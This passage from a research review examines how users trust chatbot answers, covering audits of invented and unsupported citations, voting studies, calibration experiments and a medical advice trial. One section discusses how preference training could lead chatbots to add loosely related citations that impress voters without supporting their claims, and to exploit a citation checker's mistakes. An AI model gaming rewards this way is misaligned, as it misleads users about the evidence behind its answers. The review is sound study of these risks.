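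The code had no red marks, so it better shows what evidence can do without a verdict. More than half of the people who saw it in the second experiment had little or no programming experience. They still rated wrong statements 1.6 points lower than people who saw no evidence. Ratings were a further 2.2 points lower with the panels, which could be due to the clearer layout, the red marks or both. Law and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues as showing that highlighting inconsistencies reduces overreliance, but the contradictions in that experiment were not highlighted.

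A real system would also have to detect errors before marking them. Law and colleagues introduced the errors themselves, so the marks were always correct. If the software missed an error, it would highlight the claim in blue, as it does confirmed claims, and users might then trust the claim more. The participants only rated accuracy, so the experiments don't show whether they would have made better decisions.

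*PaperTrail* (2026) suggests that people can trust a chatbot less without relying on it less. It tested an interface that links each claim in a chatbot's answer about academic research to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with a simpler one (d = 0.44), but they relied on its text to about the same extent. The study suggests that some people may have had too little time to edit the text, and correcting a doubtful claim takes more effort than noticing it.

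In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz answers with links to pages that either supported the answer or were unrelated to it. When participants opened the link, they accepted 58 per cent of answers with a supporting page and 16 per cent of those with an unrelated one. The researchers take this as a sign that checking leads to better judgements.

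But the researchers made half of the answers with each kind of link right and half wrong. If the answers that participants checked were also evenly split, participants must have rejected at least two thirds of the right ones with unrelated links. An unrelated page is a reason to suspect that the chatbot is careless, but it isn't evidence that the answer is false. In this case, a bad link could make people go from relying on the chatbot too much to relying on it too little.

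This pilot study is an illustration rather than evidence of how people generally behave. Its averages suggest that participants accepted nearly every answer when they left an unrelated link unopened, but only about 62 per cent when they left a matching link unopened. They could not tell the two kinds of link apart without opening them, so the difference is most likely due to chance or an error in the figures.

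### When citations help

These results suggest that a citation's effect depends on how many people check it, how easily they can check it, and how precisely it points to evidence about the claim. For example, suppose that 80 per cent of users would accept the wrong antibiotics answer without links. With links, suppose that 84 per cent of users who don't open any accept it, because it looks better supported, but only 60 per cent of those who open one do.

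If 10 per cent of users open a link, about 82 per cent of all users accept the error, so the links do slight harm. If 25 per cent open one, the figure is 78 per cent, so they do slight good. The two effects cancel out when about 17 per cent of users open a link. If the link went straight to a sentence stating that antibiotics don't work on colds, and this reduced acceptance among those who opened it to 44 per cent, the links would help as long as more than 10 per cent of users opened one.

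The figures are invented, and the assumption that unopened links do harm may be wrong. If people who ignore links behave as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to good pages would help no matter how few people opened them. The evidence that unopened links persuade people comes mainly from trust ratings, and the effect on those ratings was small.

How often people check sources varies greatly with the setting. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants opened sources 64 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate in the main experiment. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22 per cent of them and clicked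 on about 12 per cent. People searching for their own purposes check far less. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), only 1 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on one of the summary's sources.

At a click rate of 1 per cent, even a perfectly precise link can prevent few errors. Showing the evidence beside the claim lets users read it without leaving the answer. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence from sources when it was built into the page, for instance in a drop-down panel. In the antibiotics example, the chatbot could display the hospital's sentence directly under its own, so that users could notice the conflict even if they didn't suspect an error.

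None of these experiments separately varied how precise the citations were, how easy they were to check and whether participants checked them. Law and colleagues' panels combined all three with a verdict, and Kim and colleagues let participants decide whether to check. A clearer test would show everyone the same right and wrong answers, and vary whether the citation leads to a whole page or a single sentence and whether users must click to see it. It would also require some randomly chosen participants to read the evidence, because people who choose to check may differ from those who don't.

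The quality of the cited page would also matter in such a test. Kim and colleagues used real, mostly accurate pages, but chatbots in everyday use often cite pages that don't support their claims. If the hospital link led to a page about visiting hours, a user who opened it would learn nothing about antibiotics. The user might reasonably trust the chatbot less, but would still need another source to check the answer.

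## Records of deployed systems: whether sources support answers and whether users check

The hospital link in the antibiotics example could fail in four ways. The page may never have existed, or it may have gone offline. It may load but contain nothing about antibiotics and colds. Or it may support the claim but be a poor source, such as an article by a company that sells antibiotics. A page that repeats the chatbot's mistake is harder to catch than a dead link, because the user sees apparent confirmation instead of an error message.

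Researchers audit deployed systems to find out how often these failures occur. They send the systems many questions and check the sources given in the answers. Other researchers study what people do with the answers, using votes, saved conversations and records of clicks.

### Invented and broken links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The links came from the systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. When a link didn't work, the researchers looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a page with an archived copy as offline and a page without one as invented.

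Depending on the system, between 5.4 and 18.5 per cent of links didn't work, and between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest figures for both when running as a deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and then writes a long report. It also gave the most links, about 113 per question. OpenAI's deep research agent had a high share of broken links (10.1 per cent), but most of them had once led to real pages. None of the broken links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy.

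A missing archive copy is only indirect evidence that a cited page was invented, because the archive has not saved every page. Any real page it missed would count as invented, so the figures that Rao and colleagues call lower bounds could be too high.

They also tested three models for broken links on questions from experts in 32 fields. The rates were 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On medical questions, Claude's rate rose to 17.4 per cent. But when the researchers classified links differently on a fifth of the questions, GPT-5.1's rate was 16.0 per cent and Claude's was 4.9 per cent, so the ranking of models is not reliable. Once the models could use a program that tests links, all three rates fell below 1 per cent, so developers can prevent most broken links fairly easily.

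Models that recall references without searching can do much worse. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models produced references for computer science topics, and the share of invented ones rose with the publication year, reaching 98.75 per cent for 2025. This is probably because models have seen few papers from just before their training data ends and none from after it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 scholarly references from ten commercial models against three databases. None of the models gave references unless the request called for them, so the main risk is to people who ask for a bibliography without turning on web search.

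### Pages that do not support the claim

A cited link can work and lead to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of cited pages were on topic, but far fewer supported the specific claim.

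The table compares this result with three other audits. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) studied AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three openly available models on biomedical research questions. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes another audit of AI Overviews, which covered 98,020 claims.

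| Systems | Questions | Judge | Cited claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, September 2026 | Health | HallOumi, a model trained to check claims | 47% (57% after correction) |
| 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Research on varied topics | General language model | 39% to 77%, depending on the model |
| Three open models | Biomedical research | General language model | 37% full support, 47% partial |
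| AI Overviews, other audit | Simpler, not medical | General language model | About 89% |

Much of the variation may come from what each audit counts as support. In *OpenBioRQ*, most citations fail if only full support counts, but 84 per cent pass if partial support counts too. The remaining 16 per cent cite the wrong paper, though this figure falls to 11 per cent when a second model judges the same citations.

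Onweller and colleagues call their measure "factual accuracy", but a true claim fails their test if the cited page doesn't contain it. They also assume that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. If the model attached the citation only to the last sentence, the test is too strict on the earlier ones.

More searching was associated with worse support for claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (single actions such as a search) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The starting figures are imprecise because an agent limited to two calls makes few citations, but GPT-5.4's share had already fallen to 46 per cent at ten calls. At every limit, more than 90 per cent of links worked and led to relevant pages, so a user who glanced at the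 longer list of sources would have seen no sign that the support was weaker.

The audit by Agnoli and colleagues is the newest and the closest to the antibiotics example. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. One criterion awards points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Using HallOumi, they found support for 47.1 per cent of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. People who checked 100 statements were more lenient, so the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 69 per cent. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8 per cent of all statements in the Overviews.

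The corrected figure is still well below the 89 per cent in the other audit of AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point out that the other audit used simpler questions and a different judge. The judge can't explain the whole gap, because an earlier evaluation of AI Overviews that also used HallOumi found support for 67 per cent of statements.

Models sometimes judge citations poorly. *GhostCite* tested its 13 models on 100 references, half of them valid and half invalid, and they averaged 38 per cent accuracy in telling the two apart, worse than guessing. Deciding whether a reference is valid is a different task from comparing a claim with a page, but the result shows why audits need to compare their model judge's decisions with people's, as Agnoli and colleagues did.

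Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the share of supported statements in an Overview and its score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). GPT-4.1 assigned the scores using the doctors' criteria. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible reason is that the model writes mostly from what it learned in training and finds pages to cite afterwards. Another is that most of the lost accuracy points were for missing information, which can't be detected by checking citations.

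This result concerns whole answers, so within a single Overview, a supported statement could still be more likely to be true than an unsupported one. Some of the errors were serious. Where doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 per cent of Overviews contained at least one such claim.

### Unreliable and AI-generated sources

Judging whether a source deserves trust often takes an expert. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to review answers from an Icelandic public service before its launch. The service used Google's Gemini models to answer questions about the European Union ahead of a referendum. The experts flagged at least one source, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant, in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35 per cent). They must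 have flagged a smaller share of all the sources, since most answers cite several.

Well-written, relevant answers were no more likely than others to have sound sources. Listing trusted websites in the model's prompt raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12 to 21 per cent. These figures may not apply to English, because Icelandic has relatively few high-quality web pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites a study in which 71 to 86 per cent of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and topic.

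Agnoli and colleagues compared health sources and found that AI Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, and fewer government and hospital pages, than appeared in Google's top five ordinary results. The sources cited in AI Overviews scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as naming a qualified author, but the differences were small (d of 0.19 at most).

Some of the sources chatbots cite are written by language models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary websites. The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different sources. They extracted text from 19,154 of these sources, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, flagged 3,056 of them, or about 16 per cent.

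This is probably an underestimate. Pangram made no mistakes in a test on 200 human-written and 200 AI-generated texts, but it flagged only 69 per cent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If those articles were all AI-generated and Pangram missed the same proportion in the main sample, the true share would be about 23 per cent. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a separate study in which AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones on questions where mistakes could harm people's health or finances.

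AI-generated pages may be accurate, and the flagged ones included articles in a US government archive of medical research. The risk in citing them is that the page may not be independent of the chatbot's answer. If a language model wrote a health website's claim that antibiotics shorten colds, a chatbot that cites the website is repeating another model's mistake, but the user sees two sources that agree.

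### Changes since 2025

In March 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, compared eight AI search engines in a report for Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. According to Einarsson and colleagues, the engines cited news sources wrongly in most of the tests. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of AI assistants' answers about news. It found significant issues in 45 per cent of answers and sourcing problems in 31 per cent, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

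Einarsson and colleagues describe invented and misattributed references as a shrinking problem, and the high share of working links in *Cited but Not Verified* is consistent with this. Support for claims may have improved too, but the 2026 audits can't show it because none of them repeated the 2025 tests. The EBU and BBC figure for sourcing problems is also hard to compare with the newer results because it is a share of answers, while the newer audits mostly report shares of claims. An answer with eight citations counts as having a sourcing problem if just one of them is bad.

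Comparisons are also difficult because many audits test models in researchers' own software, not in the apps people use. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent the same mental health questions to both. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 websites, while an OpenAI model accessed through the company's developer interface cited only 21. That model searched the web for only about half of the requests. The two website counts were much closer for Google (468 and 457) and Perplexity (221 and 174).

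### Votes for answers with citations

Audits measure the quality of citations, but not whether people care about it. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected evidence on this for *Search Arena*, using a website where people could question chatbots that search the web. Two unnamed models answered each question, and the user could vote for the better answer. The site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

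The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess players. It gives each competitor a score, and the difference between two scores determines each competitor's chance of winning. Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers, such as the number of citations:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + β × (A's citations − B's citations)

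The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. A coefficient β of zero means citations are unrelated to votes after accounting for the chatbots' scores. A positive β means the answer with more citations tends to win more often than the scores alone would predict. The researchers standardized the difference in citations, so β does not give the effect of a single extra citation.

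The coefficient (β) for the total number of citations was 0.209. If two chatbots were otherwise equally good, a one-unit advantage in citations would raise a chatbot's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent.

To see whether citation quality mattered, the researchers sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and could analyse 780 of them. A Gemini model split the answers into claims and labelled the page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit advantage in either would raise the chance of winning to about 57 per cent. Contradicting citations had no significant relation to votes, but they may have been too rare to give a clear result.

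Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That is plausible, since voters could only tell them apart by opening links or recognising an obviously unsuitable page. But the similar coefficients don't mean that an irrelevant citation is worth as much as a supporting one, because the model measures each kind on its own scale. Some citations classed as irrelevant also led to pages close to the subject, whose content differed only slightly from the claims they were cited for. A user who opened one might still have found it useful.

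The analysis is also correlational, as the researchers stress. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and voters preferred longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334). A model that searches more widely may write a better answer while collecting irrelevant links. In either case, voters could favour answers with irrelevant citations for reasons other than the citations. A better test would show people the same answer with randomly chosen citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, which came close to this, random citations raised trust less than valid ones.

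### How votes could teach models to cite for effect

Even a correlation between citations and votes could influence a chatbot if its developer used such votes for preference training. The second model, which predicts the votes, would give higher scores to answers with more citations, whether or not the citations caused people to prefer those answers. The chatbot would then learn to add more citations.

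Suppose the chatbot is about to claim that antibiotics shorten colds. It could search for a supporting page, find none and drop the claim, or it could keep the claim and cite a general page about colds. If voters reward supporting and loosely related citations about equally, the second model will give them similar scores. Loosely related pages are easier to find, so training would favour citing them, and chatbots would learn to add citations that impress users without supporting the claim, even if no developer intended this.

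Votes might also favour the wrong kinds of source. In Search Arena, answers that cited social media and community sites such as Reddit did slightly better in the vote, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the questions, so this preference may be partly sensible.

These votes show that the incentive exists, but not that it has changed any chatbot. Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on them. The audits found links that work and are relevant but only weakly support the claims, which is what such training would produce. But finding a page on the right topic is easier than finding one that backs an exact claim, so the same pattern could arise without preference training. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model on votes for the same answers,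 one using votes from people who saw the citations and the other using votes from people who didn't. If the copy trained on votes from people who saw the citations then cited more pages but supported fewer of its claims, those votes would be the likely cause.

Developers can also train a chatbot by directly rewarding it when the page it cites supports its claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examines which language models could check citations for this purpose. Such a reward would remove the advantage of irrelevant links, but the chatbot might learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, just as it might otherwise exploit voters' habits.

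### How often users question answers

Voters choose between two answers, but in everyday use people see only one and may question it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for such questions in WildChat and in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of several chatbots had made public. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025. A language model labelled each user's reply to the chatbot as checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction) or accepting (carrying on without doing either).

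Users checked or challenged the chatbot in 28.7 per cent of the 368,644 exchanges in which they replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A model labelled the replies, and one person reviewed 200 with each label, agreeing with 89 per cent of the "checking" labels and 92 per cent of the "challenging" ones. The review did not measure how many such replies the model had missed.

The figure of 28.7 per cent does not measure how often users verified answers. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is still relying on the chatbot that may have made the mistake, and one who looks up the answer elsewhere without saying so may be counted as accepting it. The study also leaves out the last answer in each conversation because no reply follows it, though that may well be the answer the user acts on. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so the records can't show whether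 users questioned the wrong ones.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users questioned more than 70 per cent of answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. People fixing a computer may question more answers because they soon find out when a suggestion has failed.

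Most answers gave users little to check. Software flagged about 32 per cent as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. About two thirds of those flags were correct, so appeals to authority were probably still about 16 times as common as web addresses. The saved records may lack links that users saw. In Perplexity's records, about 40 per cent of the answers that seemed to cite something had no source attached.

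Users were more likely to question an answer when it included a web address. After adjusting for topic, length and platform, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high as for other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. This is the opposite of what one would expect if links simply reassured people. But chatbots may give links more often on disputed subjects or to users who have already asked for evidence, so the links may not have prompted the questioning.

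### How often users open links

These conversations do not record clicks, and the available figures on link opening measure different things. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. That is far more than the 1 per cent of visits that led to a click on a source in Google's AI summaries, or the 9.77 per cent of answers whose citations participants checked in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

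These figures need not conflict, even apart from the differences between the systems, because Reeves's figure counts people who say they ever click, while the Google figure counts visits. If a quarter of users opened a link in one answer out of 25 and the rest opened none, users would open links in 1 per cent of answers. An average can also hide large differences between people. In *The Decision to Verify*, some participants opened web pages for every question, while others opened none.

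Users may leave a link unopened for reasons other than misplaced trust. They may already know the answer, plan to ask a pharmacist or not believe the chatbot. The website's name can also give them some information without a click, although the audits suggest that a reputable name is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

Checking also takes time, and for many questions it isn't worth the effort. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and its linked pages would reveal half of these mistakes. A user who spent two minutes checking each answer would take 200 minutes to catch five mistakes, or 40 minutes each. That may be worthwhile to avoid an unnecessary course of antibiotics, but probably not to correct the release date of a film. If the pages would reveal only two of the ten mistakes, each would take 100 minutes to catch. Poor citations therefore give users less reason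 both to trust the answers and to open the links.

Trust is misplaced when a user believes a wrong answer because they assume the hospital's page supports it. Click records can't distinguish this user from one who correctly judged that the answer was probably right and the stakes were low. To do that, researchers would also need to know how confident each user was and whether the answer was correct.

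## Experiments comparing users' confidence with a chatbot's accuracy

In these experiments, researchers show people a chatbot's replies to questions with known answers and ask how likely each reply is to be right. The researchers can then check whether users are too confident on average, and whether users are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

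Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. If a user's confidence in the answers averages 85 per cent, it exceeds accuracy by 25 points. But an average can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers often sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

Calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

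A second user is 90 per cent confident in five of the answers and 30 per cent confident in the other five, so their average confidence of 60 per cent matches the chatbot's accuracy. If three answers in each group are right, this user is 30 points too confident about the first group and 30 points too doubtful about the second, so the calibration error is 0.30. If the first user is too confident in every group, their calibration error is 0.25, the same as their average excess confidence.

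The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got more confidence / all right-wrong pairs

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. If the first user was more confident in the right answer in 13 of them, the AUC is 13/24, or 0.54. Guessing would give about 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. Taking 25 points off each of this user's ratings would remove the excess confidence but leave the AUC at 0.54, because the answers would stay in the same order.

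### What models know and what users think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied both measures to users and to the models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, such as high-school physics and world history. A small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. Each model also explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

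The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which chatbots don't normally show to users. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter rather than the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

The calibration gap is the difference between the users' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between the users' AUC and the model's. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanations varied.

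| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small) | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
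| GPT-4o (small) | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right, so the models had information about their likely errors that the explanations did not convey. The gap between how well the models' confidence and users' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones was similar for all three models (0.14 to 0.19).

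The calibration gap was less consistent, at 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2 but only 0.024 for GPT-4o. The paper concludes that users consistently overestimated the models' accuracy, but most of the evidence for this comes from the multiple-choice questions.

The choice of questions may also have made users look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. GPT-4o answered 85 per cent of a broader set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of those in the experiment, so someone who expected it to do as well as usual would have seemed too confident. This can't explain the results for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the sample.

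Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82 per cent of these matched the model's. When the answers differed, participants were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers, even when they doubted it.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations were long, short, or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence, with median lengths for GPT-3.5 of 115, 34 and 9 words. The 179 participants saw a mixture of all nine combinations of confidence and length.

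People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for those with none, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did. If a chatbot claimed that antibiotics shorten colds, adding a paragraph on how antibiotics kill bacteria might make the claim more convincing, though it has no bearing on colds.

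Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may encourage convincing explanations, since people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

Statements of confidence strongly affected users, who trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less and "I am not sure" least. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, "I am not sure" would accompany answers with a model confidence of up to 65 per cent, and "I am sure" those above 75 per cent. Matching the wording to the model's confidence reduced users' calibration error and improved their discrimination for all three models (last column of the table).

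However, the researchers only simulated such a chatbot, by keeping just the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on those same ratings, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new users. Even averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations.

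Being better able to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones didn't help participants answer more questions correctly. They could see that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to give. Outside an experiment, they could have looked up the answer or asked an expert.

Wording that matches a model's confidence is also only as informative as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated model that has an AUC of 0.71, close to the average in the published studies the paper reviews. If a quarter of the model's answers are wrong, reducing the error rate to 5 per cent by withholding low-confidence answers would also mean withholding 52 per cent of the right ones.

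Newer models are often overconfident when researchers ask them to state their confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A chatbot that gave users its confidence figure could therefore mislead them even if it was right more often than its competitors.

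### Newer tests of users' confidence

The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now old, but newer experiments have also found that people's confidence differs little between correct and incorrect AI answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence in each decision on a seven-point scale. Without an explanation, confidence averaged 5.86 when the advice was correct and 5.70 when it was incorrect. Across all the explanation conditions, the difference was statistically significant but very small. However, participants were rating confidence in their own decisions, so a rating can be high because the participant rejected bad advice.

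*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. When participants overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Someone who overrode advice at random would reject three right suggestions for every wrong one, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. Richer ways of presenting the advice made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the advice was usually right, more agreement leads to more correct decisions, even though users are no better at spotting errors.

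*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants almost stopped declining to answer when AI advice was available, although the advice was usually wrong. When they earned nothing for accuracy, they became much more confident and much less accurate. When they were paid for correct answers, they asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less than people without AI. These results may not apply to chatbots that are usually right.

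### Behaviour that goes with accepting errors

Asking people how likely an answer is to be right may make them more sceptical. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, took no confidence ratings during their tasks for a similar reason. Instead, they recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people, mostly students, as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to make mistakes.

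Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking of the survival items and defended it, for instance by claiming that matches were crucial on the moon. It could introduce 11 errors into the summary and 20 into the travel advice. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of these errors that remained in the participant's work. For the survival task, it compared the participant's rankings with and without the chatbot.

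Software grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers identified five patterns:

- In trip planning, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- People with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully before they used the chatbot.
- In the survival task, some people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer once and then finished the ranking themselves.
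- In the summary task, people with high overreliance moved large blocks of text, while others corrected individual words and sentences.
- Some people with high overreliance hesitated and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer.

The last pattern shows that doubt does not always prevent overreliance. One participant asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another described disagreeing with the chatbot until "it convinced me." Both raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the error. Only nine people showed this pattern. The chatbot also had instructions never to back down, so a model that corrected itself might have helped them.

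The score partly measures copying, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph keeps the errors in it. Reading the task first is a more useful sign because it comes before any error. But the time limit or a lack of interest in the task could explain both careless reading and accepted errors, and the researchers don't claim that one caused the other.

### Advisers that speak for an organisation

People usually use a hospital's or an airline's chatbot to get something done, not to judge its accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether users of such chatbots notice errors. It distinguishes between scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance.

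They found few direct studies of these chatbots, so most of their evidence comes from related settings, such as AI search and quizzes. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. The studies therefore often show that people accepted wrong answers, but not whether they missed the errors or noticed them and did nothing.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. In one study, people choosing a car were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, even when the tool led them to less accurate decisions.

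An organisation's name could plausibly make users less sceptical of its chatbot, especially if its marketing presents the chatbot as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues treat this as an open question. They describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. An organisation may therefore be liable for such errors, but the case doesn't establish how often customers believe them. The effect may also depend on what users already know, since an official voice helped health workers in Rajasthan to reject errors about guidelines they had studied.

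### Why patients did worse than the chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford. It compared how well chatbots performed alone with how well people performed with their help. The 1,298 participants had to identify a medical condition that might explain the symptoms described to them and decide what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever resources they normally would.

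When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose an appropriate course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. According to the summary by Blanchard and colleagues, people using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent and less than 44.2 per cent of the time, respectively. They did no better than the control group.

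Such a large loss could come from poor communication, too little trust or both. If the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of conversations, users must have failed to adopt it in nearly two thirds of them. If users left out so many symptoms that the chatbots named a relevant condition in only 35 per cent of conversations, the same result could have occurred even if users always followed the chatbot.

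Communication was clearly part of the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information. The chatbots also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. The results don't show that people trusted the chatbots too much, and any user who rejected a correct suggestion trusted it too little. To find out how far trust contributed to the problem, researchers would need to count how often users rejected a relevant condition the chatbot had suggested, and ask users how confident they were in its suggestions.

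The trial also shows why a model's test score is a poor guide to how much to trust it. A user who heard that a chatbot identifies 95 per cent of conditions might reasonably be 95 per cent confident in its answer. But if the user forgot to mention a stiff neck, the same model's answer would be less reliable than that. Users' confidence should therefore match the accuracy of the answers they receive.

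All three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions, which could reduce the loss without any change in trust.

### When users trust a chatbot too little

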